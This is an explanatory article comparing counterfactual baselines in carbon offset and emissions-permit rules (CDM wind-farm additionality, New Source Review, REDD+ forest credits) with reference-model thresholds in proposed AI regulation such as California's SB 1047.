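# Regulating by comparison with a system that does not exist: carbon baselines and AI reference models

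## What a counterfactual baseline is and why rules use one

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, product or model under review. Regulators use one when they care about the difference between two cases but can measure only one of them. Climate negotiators have worked with baselines since the late 1990s, mostly to decide how many tonnes of avoided emissions to pay for. In the 2020s the same kind of comparison appeared in proposed rules for artificial intelligence, where the baseline is sometimes a model that nobody has trained.

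Carbon markets are the older use of counterfactual baselines. In February 2026, a United Nations body approved the first credits under the carbon market created by the Paris Agreement, for a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. The credits represent emissions that did not occur and so cannot be measured directly. Someone had to estimate what the same kitchens would have emitted with their old stoves. According to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), updated values and more conservative calculations left the project with about 40% fewer credits than the UN's older scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, would have issued for the same stoves.

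The AI example is SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California legislature in 2024 to place safety duties on developers of very large AI models. The March 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, includes a statement by Wiener that the largest models at the time used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of that amount. The second test therefore compared models with a system that did not exist. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

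An offset credit is a certificate for one tonne of emissions avoided or removed, which a buyer can set against a tonne of its own. A reduction has additionality if it would not have happened without the offset programme. This requirement goes back to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Article 12.5(c), as quoted in *Baseline Setting* by the Institute for Global Environmental Strategies (IGES) in Japan, refers to reductions "additional to any that would occur in the absence" of the project. *The Core Carbon Principles*, published by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for credits, requires the reduction to depend on the incentive that credit revenue creates. Testing for additionality and setting a baseline both involve working out what would have happened without that incentive. According to the Offset Guide, if a project would have gone ahead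 anyway, the baseline scenario and the project are in principle the same, and the correct number of credits is zero.

In AI regulation, a reference model is the model, real or imagined, against which a rule compares another model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and it is a rough guide to ability. Wiener defended the number on the grounds that average performance rises predictably with compute, while performance on any single task rises less predictably. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. SB 1047 also had one, which included the ability to enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million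 of damage. This threshold also involved a comparison, since the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model".

### Why legislators compare

Suppose a programme paid every household that owns an efficient stove. Some of those households would have bought the stove anyway, so paying them would change nothing. A baseline is meant to exclude these households from the count, so that the programme pays only for the difference it makes.

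An offset programme whose credits have no reductions behind them can raise emissions as well as waste money, because buyers use the credits to cover their own emissions. Korean companies can use some of the Myanmar credits in their country's emissions trading system, where firms must cover their emissions with permits. A credit with no reduction behind it would let a Korean plant emit an extra tonne when none had been saved in Myanmar.

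The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge. An AI model that repeats information available in any library adds little danger, and a legislator may want to regulate only the danger the model adds. The words "without access" in SB 1047's threshold set that limit.

Legislators also use comparisons to keep a rule current. Developers learn to train models more efficiently, so a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations, and a law that counts only operations will not cover it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gives this as the purpose of the bill's second test. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice, and that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. Both sides expected a fixed number to become outdated, but they disagreed on whether a comparison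 would solve the problem.

Comparison with another system is also attractive where no accepted standard of safety exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most AI risk-management standards predate general-purpose models, and that rapid technical change has left no stable scientific consensus. Legislators therefore have no agreed absolute level to copy into a statute. They can instead write "as capable as" some other system, but this helps only to the extent that someone knows how capable that system is.

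### The arithmetic of an error

Carbon credits are based on emission reductions, which are calculated as baseline emissions minus the project's actual emissions. A higher baseline therefore brings participants more credits, as IGES notes in a paper written from their perspective.

Call the true baseline B and the actual emissions A, so that a correct programme issues B − A credits. Now let someone overstate the baseline by a fraction e. The programme issues

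B(1 + e) − A = (B − A) + eB

credits. The surplus is eB, and as a share of the tonnes truly avoided it is eB/(B − A). With B = 100, A = 90 and an error of 5%, the programme issues 15 credits for 10 tonnes avoided, which is 50% too many. A modest error in the baseline has become a tenfold larger error in the credits, because the baseline is large and the difference is small. It is like finding the weight of a letter by weighing the postman with and without it.

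How bad this gets depends on how much the project achieves. The table keeps the baseline at 100 tonnes and the error at 5%.

| Actual emissions | Tonnes truly avoided | Credits issued | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 90 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| 99 | 1 | 6 | 500% |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | every credit is false |

The lower rows are plausible. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of earlier evidence, reports an estimate by Probst and colleagues that 16% of issued credits represent real reductions. That is about six credits for each real tonne, the same ratio as in the third row. The estimate covers many kinds of project and fault, so it does not show that baselines were typically 5% too high. But where projects achieve little, a small baseline error can cause over-crediting on this scale.

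Baseline errors can also give a project too few credits. If the same baseline is understated by 5%, the project that avoided 10 tonnes gets only 5 credits. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) describes a less obvious way that reductions can go uncredited. Conventional accounting gives no credit to turbines that their owners would have built without offset money. But if the offset price rises afterwards, the operators have a reason to produce more electricity, perhaps by spending less time on maintenance, and emissions fall elsewhere. Conventional accounting misses that reduction.

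A regulator who fears over-crediting could set the baseline low. *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard from the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC) that has been in force for the Paris Agreement market since 16 May 2025, allows this by separating business as usual from the crediting baseline. Business as usual is a plausible level of emissions without the project. The crediting baseline is the level from which the programme counts credits, and it must be below a cautious estimate of business as usual. UN Climate Change's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* gives the example of a baseline 10% below business as usual. In the worked case above, the baseline would then be 90, and the project that really avoided 10 tonnes would earn no credits.

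Such a project may never start. *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2013) describes the trade-off for whole countries. Because participation is voluntary, a developing country may rationally stay out if its baseline is too strict, and the world then loses reductions that would have been cheap.

An error in estimating the baseline has a different effect when the baseline sets a threshold. Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least as high as the reference model on some benchmark. If the reference model's true score is 82 points and the regulator estimates 80, the law wrongly covers a model that scores 81, but the error makes no difference for models that score 60 or 95. If the regulator estimated 84 instead, the law would wrongly exclude a model that scores 83.

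So an error in a carbon baseline gives each project too many or too few credits, while an error in a threshold leaves most developers unaffected but decides whether the rule's duties apply to a few. Under the March 2024 version of SB 1047, a developer just inside the threshold had to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities. If it could not, it had to build in a way to shut the model down fully, among other safeguards. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour. A developer just outside the threshold had none of these duties. How much the two points matter depends on how many models score near the threshold.

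### What a rule can compare with

Five kinds of reference recur, and each asks the regulator to take something different on trust.

- **A past record.** The regulator uses emissions from the years before the project. The figures exist, but using them assumes that nothing else would have changed.
- **A projection.** An analyst forecasts what the party would have done. *Baselines for Greenhouse Gas Reductions* calls this unavoidable for large projects without obvious counterparts: the analyst simulates the investment decision and asks what, if anything, the sponsor would have built without offset money.
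- **A comparison group.** Similar households, plants or plots outside the project stand in for those inside it. The same paper finds this suitable for projects that bundle many small activities, provided there are enough untouched units to compare. A relative of the method, in the draft second version of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, takes the average of the best performers in similar circumstances, at most the top 20%.
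- **An existing system.** The draft also allows a comparison with the best available technology, meaning the one with the lowest emissions per unit of output among those that people in the area can obtain, that make economic sense and that are environmentally sound. An AI rule can name a model already on the market in the same way.
- **An imagined system.** The rule gives a specification that nothing yet meets, like the 2024 model in Wiener's bill. The regulator has to infer its performance from other models.

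These kinds are not always separate in practice. The UNFCCC definition of business as usual covers emissions "prior to or in the absence of" the project, which includes both a past record and a projection. The two match only if nothing besides the project was about to change. If a family that cooks with wood was already saving for a gas stove, the record would show emissions from wood, while the projection would show emissions from gas.

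A regulator can avoid that dispute by using the best available technology as the baseline, which holds the project to a common standard. This baseline can't be wrong about what the family would have done, because it isn't a prediction of their plans. It can still be a poor standard that gives projects too much or too little credit.

### Indeterminacy, manipulation and auditability

A baseline is indeterminate when a rule's wording and the facts allow several baselines and don't single one out. *Further clarifications to define what is the baseline scenario*, by the Clean Development Mechanism's panel of methodology experts (the CDM Meth Panel), lists the continuation of current practice and the project itself as possible scenarios, then adds that "many others could be envisaged". UNFCCC's *Twenty-second meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) provides a current example.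 The Supervisory Body, which runs the Paris Agreement market, asked its experts whether a cookstove benchmark should use the average of the best performers or, where the data are heavily skewed, their median. Both statistics are reasonable choices, but they can give different numbers of credits for the same stoves.

Manipulation means influencing the baseline, or the data behind it, to gain credits or escape a duty. Before negotiators had finished the Kyoto rules, *Discussions at the CDM Workshop on Baseline Issue*, from the Japanese research institute GISPRI, warned that baselines leave room for gaming. A wind-farm developer, for instance, could understate the income it expects from selling electricity, so that the farm appears to need offset money. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets* explains that this is hard to catch because project revenue is the developer's private information. An AI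 developer whose model is near a threshold has a similar incentive to raise the estimate of what the reference model can do, because a higher estimate makes its own model more likely to fall below it.

Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can check a baseline from records or by repeating a test. In March 2025, the American Forest Foundation auctioned more than a million forest credits with a "dynamic" baseline, which was meant to fix a known fault in such credits. In *Dynamic baselines close an offsets loophole*, Zarakas and Badgley (2025) welcomed the method but warned that the public could hardly assess its results without better project data, starting with the locations of the trees. The foundation can close that gap by publishing the locations. There is no such remedy for an imagined AI model, because an outsider can rerun a benchmark only on a model that exists.

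## How offset programmes and emissions permits write a baseline down

Two long-running programmes turn a counterfactual into a number on a form. The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) rewards developers for emissions they avoid. New Source Review, part of the US Clean Air Act, determines whether the owner of a factory or power station needs a permit before altering it. In both, the firm that gains from a high baseline also supplies most of the figures used to set it.

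### From the Kyoto test to an approved method

Through the CDM, projects in developing countries earned credits that industrialised countries could count towards their Kyoto Protocol targets. Article 12(5)(c) of the Protocol required additionality but gave no way of testing for it. Governments agreed on a procedure in 2001, in the Marrakesh Accords. The Accords define the baseline as the scenario that "reasonably represents" emissions without the project, and they treat a baseline as reasonable if the developer derived it with a method approved by the CDM's Executive Board (UNFCCC 2001). An objector could still argue that a developer had misapplied the method, but arguing that the method itself produced the wrong baseline was much less useful.

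The Accords let a developer base its baseline on one of three things: actual or historical emissions, the emissions of a technology that would be an economically attractive investment after allowing for barriers, or the average emissions of similar projects from the previous five years that rank in the top 20% of their category. The developer picks the approach it considers most appropriate and must justify the choice. In a region that has long burned coal but where investors now build gas plants, the first approach gives a coal baseline and the second a gas one. (The Paris Agreement's market allows historical emissions only with a downward adjustment, according to UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the implementation of methodological principles, approaches and methods*.) The Accords also let a baseline rise above current emissions where the host country's circumstances justify it. This is fair to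 a country whose demand for electricity is growing, but it means the auditor has to check a forecast rather than a record of past emissions.

The auditor is an accredited firm that the developer selects and hires. Once the auditor asks the Executive Board to register a project, registration becomes final after eight weeks unless a country involved or at least three board members request a review. Developers may not treat the information behind their baseline and additionality claims as confidential, which helps outsiders somewhat in checking those claims.

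### A wind farm's credits

A hypothetical wind farm generates 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year. It emits nothing, so its credits depend on the emissions from the electricity it replaces. Analysts express these emissions as the grid's emission factor, in tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh.

It isn't obvious which electricity the farm replaces. When the wind blows, existing coal and gas plants burn less fuel, and these might emit 1.0 tonne per MWh. Over several years the farm may also save someone from building another power station, and new stations are cleaner, at perhaps 0.6 tonnes. If the method gives the two effects equal weight, the emission factor is 0.8 and the farm earns

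100,000 MWh × 0.8 tonnes per MWh = 80,000 credits a year.

Counting only existing plants would give 100,000 credits, and counting only new ones would give 60,000. In *Baseline recommendations for greenhouse gas mitigation projects in the electric power sector*, Kartha, Lazarus and Bosi (2004) call this estimate the key methodological challenge. They compare standardising the method, its parameters or the emission rate itself, each of which would leave the developer less choice. The data on fuel and output come from power companies, so the developer has little private information to exploit at this stage.

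The developer also chooses how long the farm can earn credits. A ten-year period, which cannot be renewed, gives the farm 800,000 credits. A seven-year period can be renewed twice, which covers a working life of 20 years and gives up to 1.6 million. But at each renewal an auditor must confirm that the baseline is still valid or update it with new data, and a cleaner grid would then mean fewer credits.

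### The return on investment

The farm earns these credits only if it counts as additional. Under CDM Executive Board guidance, a project is additional if its emissions are below those of its baseline. A wind farm emits less than any grid that burns coal, so the rule cannot exclude a wind farm there until someone works out whether the developer would have built it anyway.

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out how to test whether a project is additional. A developer can first try to show that the project is the first of its kind, in which case it counts as additional. Otherwise, the developer lists the realistic alternatives, including building the same wind farm without credits. The list depends on who is investing, since a public utility might be able to build a coal plant instead, while an independent wind company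 might not. The developer then removes illegal alternatives, unless it can show that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law. If the only alternative left is the wind farm without credits, the project isn't additional.

The usual next step is an investment analysis, in which the developer shows that the project would not be profitable enough without credits. Suppose the farm costs $50 million to build and $1 million a year to run, and sells its electricity at $60 per MWh for 20 years. Its net income is $5 million a year. The internal rate of return is the value of r that makes 20 years of this income, discounted at r, equal to the cost:

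50 = 5/(1 + r) + 5/(1 + r)² + … + 5/(1 + r)²⁰

Without credits, the farm would return 7.8%. If investors in this market require 10%, the farm passes the test because its return is too low to attract them. Selling credits at $12.50 each would add $1 million a year and raise the return to 10.3%, so in this case the farm would be built because of the credits.

If the developer expects a tariff of $70, the extra $10 per MWh also adds $1 million a year, and the return is again 10.3%, but without any credits. The farm then fails the test and receives no credits instead of 80,000 a year.

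| Expected tariff per MWh | Return investors require | Return without credits | Credits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10% | 7.8% | 80,000 |
| $66 | 10% | 9.3% | 80,000 |
| $70 | 10% | 10.3% | 0 |
| $70 | 11% | 10.3% | 80,000 |

The farm would lose all its credits if the electricity tariff rose slightly, to just under $69. No plausible dispute about the emission factor would have as large an effect. Cutting the factor from 0.8 to 0.7, for example, would reduce the farm's credits by an eighth.

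How much the developer can gain from this depends on where the tariff comes from. An auditor can check a price that the government has fixed for 20 years much more easily than one that the developer has yet to negotiate or will take from the market. Under the tool, revenue excludes credits but only "possibly" includes subsidies. The CDM Executive Board's *Clarifications on the treatment of national and/or sectoral policies and regulations* sorts policies into four types, and distinguishes those that favour high-emission technologies from those that favour cleaner ones. An analyst therefore has to classify a subsidy, such as a $10 premium for wind power, before deciding whether to count it.

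The last row of the table shows that changing the required return can also reverse the result. One more percentage point of risk premium makes the $70 farm additional again. Developers may derive the required return from government bond rates plus a risk premium, from bankers' views of the cost of finance, or from an official benchmark. The tool limits this choice by requiring standard market figures. A company can use its own internal rate only if nobody else could carry out the project and it has applied the same rate to similar projects before.

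A sensitivity analysis is meant to identify results as fragile as this one. The farm passes only if the conclusion holds under "reasonable variations" in the critical assumptions, but the tool does not define "reasonable" as a percentage. The farm still passes if the $60 tariff is raised by 10% to $66, but fails if the tariff is raised by 15% to $69.

A developer whose project fails this test can still turn to a barrier analysis and show, for example, that the country has no trained technicians or that banks will not lend for such projects. The barrier must prevent the project but leave at least one alternative open, and registration under the CDM must help to overcome it. Anecdotes alone are not enough, but written opinions from independent experts are acceptable. This seems the least rigorous part of the procedure, because an auditor has no calculation to repeat.

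Finally, a common-practice check looks at how widely similar projects have spread. The tool refers wind power to separate guidelines. For project types outside its listed categories, it excludes other CDM projects from the count of similar projects, so a technology could spread through a whole region without becoming common practice if every developer had applied for credits.

*Investment Additionality in the CDM* reports that, in a sample of 222 registered projects, credit revenue added less than two percentage points to the return of 26% of them. Wind and hydro projects typically gained less than landfill gas and biogas projects. In the worked example, a credit price of $5 would raise the return from 7.8% to 8.8%, still short of the 10% that investors supposedly require. If the developer builds the farm anyway, it probably did not need a 10% return. The investment analysis does not check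 for this. Economists later used data on Indian wind farms to investigate whether such projects would have gone ahead without the credits.

### New Source Review and the choice of a past

In 1977 the US Congress exempted existing plants from the strict pollution controls it imposed on new ones, but only until their owners made changes that increased emissions. An owner who makes such a change needs a permit and must install modern controls, so owners want to show that a change won't raise emissions significantly. eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal regulation, sets the threshold for a significant increase in each pollutant, such as 40 tons a year for sulphur dioxide and 0.6 tons a year for lead.

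Before construction begins, the owner of an existing plant calculates

increase = projected actual emissions − baseline actual emissions.

If the result reaches the significant amount, the owner then counts other recent increases and decreases at the same plant. The owner needs a permit only if the net increase is also significant.

The baseline is average emissions over 24 consecutive months chosen by the owner. A power station's owner can choose any such period from the five years before construction, and owners in other industries can go back ten years. Suppose the owner of a cement kiln plans to rebuild it. The kiln emitted 500 tons of sulphur dioxide a year during a building boom eight years ago, 450 tons a year during a smaller boom four years ago, and 400 tons in each of the last two years. The owner projects that it will emit 530 tons a year after the work.

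| Baseline period | Baseline (tons) | Emissions counted after the change (tons) | Increase (tons) | Above the 40-ton threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two years | 400 | 530 | 130 | Yes |
| Best two of the last five | 450 | 530 | 80 | Yes |
| Best two of the last ten | 500 | 530 | 30 | No |
| Best two of the last five, less 50 tons for demand growth | 450 | 480 | 30 | No |

With the ten-year window, the kiln's owner needs no permit. A power station with the same history would have only the five-year window, and the change would far exceed the threshold.

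The owner can't pick a period for which it lacks adequate records, and it must deduct emissions that broke the law at the time. Outside the power industry, it must also adjust for limits that came into force later. If a newer limit would have held the kiln to 440 tons during the boom, the baseline drops to 440 and the increase becomes 90. An inspector can check each of these corrections against documents, unlike a developer's expected tariff.

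The ten-year window dates from a 2002 rule by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). States and environmental groups challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, which decided *New York v. EPA* in 2005. The opinion (on FindLaw as *State of New York, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*) records a dispute over what counts as an increase. The states argued that to judge whether a weather system raises the temperature, one compares the new temperature with the temperature just before the system arrived, not with that of ten years ago. EPA replied that this comparison is misleading if the system arrives in the evening, because the earlier temperature is a daytime one. The statute did not specify a method, and the court accepted EPA's as a permissible reading.

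EPA relied on a study of business cycles in nine industries from 1982 to 1994. The cycles lasted three to eight years, and the study recommended using at least ten years of data to capture a whole one. The environmental groups objected that an industry with short cycles could choose among two or three peaks. This is a good objection, since a window long enough for the industry with the slowest cycle is generous to all the others. The court answered that EPA could trade some accuracy for a simple rule. Under the previous rule, owners normally used the last two years, and those who wanted a different period had to persuade officials that it was more representative, which led to long disputes.

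The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, calculated that the window would allow 1,273 large sources in twelve states to emit nearly 1.4 million more tons of pollution. EPA rejected the figure, partly because the group had assumed that plants would return to their old emissions peaks. The agency thought only about 3% of sources might get a higher baseline, but conceded that it lacked the data to tell whether total emissions would rise or fall.

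### Projected emissions and the growth in demand

For the other half of the calculation, the owner forecasts the plant's highest annual emissions in the five years after it resumes regular operation, or in ten years for some projects that expand capacity. The owner must consider its own business plans, including its highest projections, and what it has told other regulators. Before 2002 most industries had to assume that a changed plant would run at full capacity. In an earlier case that the court describes, a Puerto Rican cement company wanted to replace kilns that ran 60% of the time with a cleaner one. The new kiln would pollute less per hour, but at full capacity it would emit more in a year than the old ones had, so the company needed a permit.

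A forecast of actual emissions avoids that result, but it may include increases caused by higher demand for the product rather than by the project. The regulation therefore requires owners to exclude emissions that the plant could have accommodated during the baseline period and that are unrelated to the project, including those from growth in demand. In the last row of the table, a power station's owner attributes 50 tons to demand, which reduces the calculated increase from 80 tons to 30.

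Engineering records can show whether the plant could have run harder in the baseline years, but whether the extra running is unrelated to the project is a counterfactual question. If a boiler used to break down often and the project makes it reliable, the owner may sell more electricity both because demand has grown and because the boiler now works. In 1998 EPA had doubted that these causes could be separated, since any change in output in a market economy might be called a response to demand. Companies answered with clearer cases, such as a product that becomes a fad or an accident at a rival's factory, and the court allowed EPA to change its position.

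Measuring emissions after the project only partly solves the problem. If the project causes a significant increase, the owner needed a permit regardless of its forecast, but an inspector who sees emissions rise must still show that the project caused the rise. The exclusion was later central to the government's long case against the utility DTE Energy. The 2002 rule made such cases harder by letting owners keep no records when they saw no "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase. EPA told the court that it had inherent powers to inspect plants and request information. The judges replied that "even inherent authority depends on evidence", and ordered the agency to justify the record-keeping exemption or replace it.

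## When several baselines are defensible: the dispute over forest credits

The owner of a cement kiln can choose a baseline from the kiln's past emissions. A forest that is still standing has no comparable record, because little of it has been cleared. Developers who sell credits for protecting forests therefore have to take their baseline from another source, and researchers have argued since 2020 about which source to use.

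These projects are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. A developer typically pays for patrols, less destructive farming and work with local communities, and earns credits for the trees that people would otherwise have cut. Verra, the largest certifier of carbon credits, certified most of the projects in dispute.

### Predicting the loss of a forest

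The developer starts by choosing a reference region, an area where the forest and the pressures on it are supposed to resemble those at the project site. It measures how fast the region lost forest over about ten years, then projects the average or the trend forward. Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) gives an example in round numbers. If the region lost 1% of its forest a year, and the project covers 100,000 hectares that each hold 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the baseline is

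1% × 100,000 hectares × 300 tonnes per hectare = 300,000 tonnes a year.

Verra approved four main methods for this calculation. In two of them, the developer applies the region's rate more or less directly to the project. In the other two, which are the most popular, the developer first ranks every pixel on a map of the region by its risk of being cleared, using features such as roads, rivers and slopes. The developer then assigns each year's predicted loss to the riskiest pixels and counts only the loss that falls inside the project's boundary.

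West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, applied all four methods to the same four forests and built seven baselines for each. The work grew out of a 2023 review at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for by Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group that opposes using forest credits as offsets. The table gives the cumulative deforestation, in hectares, that each baseline predicted.

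| Project | Lowest of seven | Highest of seven | Highest ÷ lowest | Developer's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, to 2018 | 363 | 8,713 | 24 | 4,547 |
| Peru, to 2017 | 3,092 | 77,943 | 25 | 26,528 |
| DR Congo, to 2020 | 11,271 | 60,512 | 5 | 66,896 |
| Colombia, to 2020 | 931 | 3,166 | 3 | 8,735 |

On average, the highest baseline was more than 14 times the lowest, although Brazil and Peru account for most of that. In Brazil, much of the spread came from the choice between two ranking algorithms in the same software package. The developers' baselines were higher than 23 of the 28 alternatives, but this is weaker evidence than the spread because the researchers did not always have the developers' data. For the Congolese project, they had to use a different reference region because the official one lies about 650 km from the forest and breaks the rules of the other methods.

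Developers who use a risk map are supposed to test whether it correctly predicts clearings that have already happened. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of nine projects in which the best score was 11.7% out of a possible 100% and three projects scored below 1%. A map can get the regional total right while putting the clearings in the wrong places, but in these methods the location of the clearings determines how many of them count towards the project's baseline.

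### Comparing with forests that had no project

Someone who evaluates a project years later can look at what happened to other forests in the meantime. One way to do this is to build a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose combined history of clearing matches that of the project. If area j lost Dⱼ hectares in a given year and has weight wⱼ, the estimated loss without the project is

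w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + …

The analyst chooses the weights to fit the years before the project and then keeps them fixed. Suppose a forest was losing 300 hectares a year, while two similar forests were losing 200 and 600. Weights of ¾ and ¼ reproduce the 300. After the project starts, the government cracks down on illegal clearing everywhere, and the two comparison forests lose only 100 and 300 hectares a year. The synthetic control's loss is now 150. If the project forest lost 120, the project saved 30 hectares that year. A baseline that extended the old rate would have credited it with 180.

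Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012. *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 projects with synthetic controls built from registered rural properties. Four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls. The researchers repeated the calculation on properties without projects to see how large a gap could arise by chance, and only one of the four gaps was larger. Even for that project, Maísa, nearly 40% of the credits sold were probably not additional. All the baselines that extended historical trends had overstated the loss. They would have understated it if an unexpected threat, such as fire, had spread through the region.

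Brazil's crackdown was unusual, so the next study, which covered countries without a comparable fall in deforestation, was a better test of the methods. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, examined projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. Of the 26 sites with adequate matches, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The 18 projects with enough published data to count credits were expected to generate 89 million by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported 5.5 million, or 6.2%. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) put the unsupported share at about 94%.

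A different comparison gave a result much more favourable to the projects. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared individual pixels, each about 30 metres across, instead of whole sites. They paired each sampled pixel in 40 projects with a pixel outside the projects in the same country and type of forest, with similar elevation, slope, distance to towns and distance to recent clearing. Over the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower in the projects, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 68%.

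The two results are compatible. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues measured the reduction against forest loss in matched pixels, while West and colleagues measured it against the loss that developers had predicted. Most of these forests were losing little to begin with. As West and colleagues point out, the matched pixels lost about 0.4% a year and the project pixels 0.2%. Their own estimates of the reduction in Peru and Africa were about as large as that difference. A project that halves a small loss has done something useful, but it can still have sold several times more credits than the reduction justified.

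### Mitchard's criticism and the later evidence

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra, but their objections still need an answer.

One objection concerns arithmetic. West and colleagues divided the credits they could support by the 89 million that developers expected before the projects began. Verra issues credits only after an audit, and had issued about 65 million to these projects. Verra made a similar complaint about journalists who compared Guizar-Coutiño's results with developers' predictions. Mitchard and colleagues also found an error in the conversion from hectares to tonnes. Correcting the total and the conversion raises the supported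 share from 6.1%, their figure for the published study, to 9.8%.

The satellite data could matter far more. The study used a global map whose makers warn against estimating areas by counting its pixels. If the map detects a share R of real clearings and wrongly marks a share F of standing forest as cleared, then

measured reduction = true reduction × (R − F).

For the drier parts of sub-Saharan Africa, Mitchard and colleagues take R = 0.19 and F = 0.08 from a field study, so the map would show only 11% of any real reduction. For wet tropical forest, the map makers' own figures are 0.83 and 0.002, so it would show 83%. Dividing the corrected 9.8% by these factors gives about 89% with the African figures and 12% with the wet-forest ones, so the verdict could depend on which error rates apply. The sites with significant reductions were in Peru, Colombia and Cambodia, where the wet-forest figures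 are probably the better guide. In Africa, the site-by-site analysis found no reduction to scale up, though it might have missed one because the map is so poor there.

The most damaging objection to the results for single projects is that the comparison areas were poorly matched. The Congolese project lies in dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were savanna woodland. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, yet none of the comparison areas was in a logging concession. Mitchard and colleagues reran the analysis without a filter that had favoured comparison areas with similar clearing around their edges, and the result changed sign at seven sites. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares of forest to losing 2,500 hectares more than its control. West and colleagues had accepted nearly all their controls after checking them against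 the years just before each project, but under two stricter checks, 24 of 30 failed.

West and colleagues accept part of this in their 2025 article, writing that results can be sensitive to the choice of method and that no single way of evaluating projects afterwards is definitive. The main defence of the overall finding has been to combine different methods. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. They found that 36 of the 44 had reduced deforestation, but that the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much as the evaluations supported. Nine large issuers accounted for much of the excess, and without them the ratio was about 4. Three projects had claimed too little.

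Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about satellite maps. In 36 project areas, a European map used in several of the evaluations showed more deforestation than the developers' own maps, with a median of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. Mitchard had criticised a different map, and the developers had not published the rates for their reference areas, so the test doesn't answer that criticism of the 2023 study. It does show that over-crediting appears without the map he criticised.

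The reference regions are a better explanation. At the 17 projects that had published maps of them, these regions were easier to reach and had less forest left than the project areas. One region in Peru was right next to its project, but the average journey to a health centre, a rough measure of remoteness, took 14 hours from the region and 26 from the project. The reference regions lost forest about 1.7 times as fast as the evaluators' matched areas, although with only 17 projects that difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate, with uncertainty, that the projections developers built on these regions contributed even more to the excess than the regions did.

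Matched areas might differ from project areas in ways that nobody measured. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets*, a University of Oxford study led by Guizar-Coutiño, tested how strong such hidden differences would have to be to explain the over-crediting. It reports that for many projects they would have to be implausibly strong.

Two other estimates are somewhat more favourable to the projects. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, used synthetic controls on 52 projects and found better results in Brazil and Africa than West had. According to iDiv, the German research centre where a co-author works, 21 of the study's 66 areas had significantly less deforestation than expected. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of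 the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimated that 25% of avoided-deforestation credits were backed by actual emission reductions, according to *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*.

| Estimate | What the percentage is a share of | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, 2023 | Credits developers expected | 6% |
| The published version, with Mitchard and colleagues' two corrections | Credits issued | 10% |
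| Swinfield and colleagues, 2026 | Avoided deforestation claimed | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues, 2025 | Tradable credits | 13% |
| Probst and colleagues, 2024 | Credits issued | 25% |

The five estimates overlap because Swinfield and colleagues included the studies by West and by Tang, and many of the same projects appear in more than one study. Still, the estimates are based on different maps and different ways of choosing comparison areas, and none is close to 100%.

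### Missing data and unfinished questions

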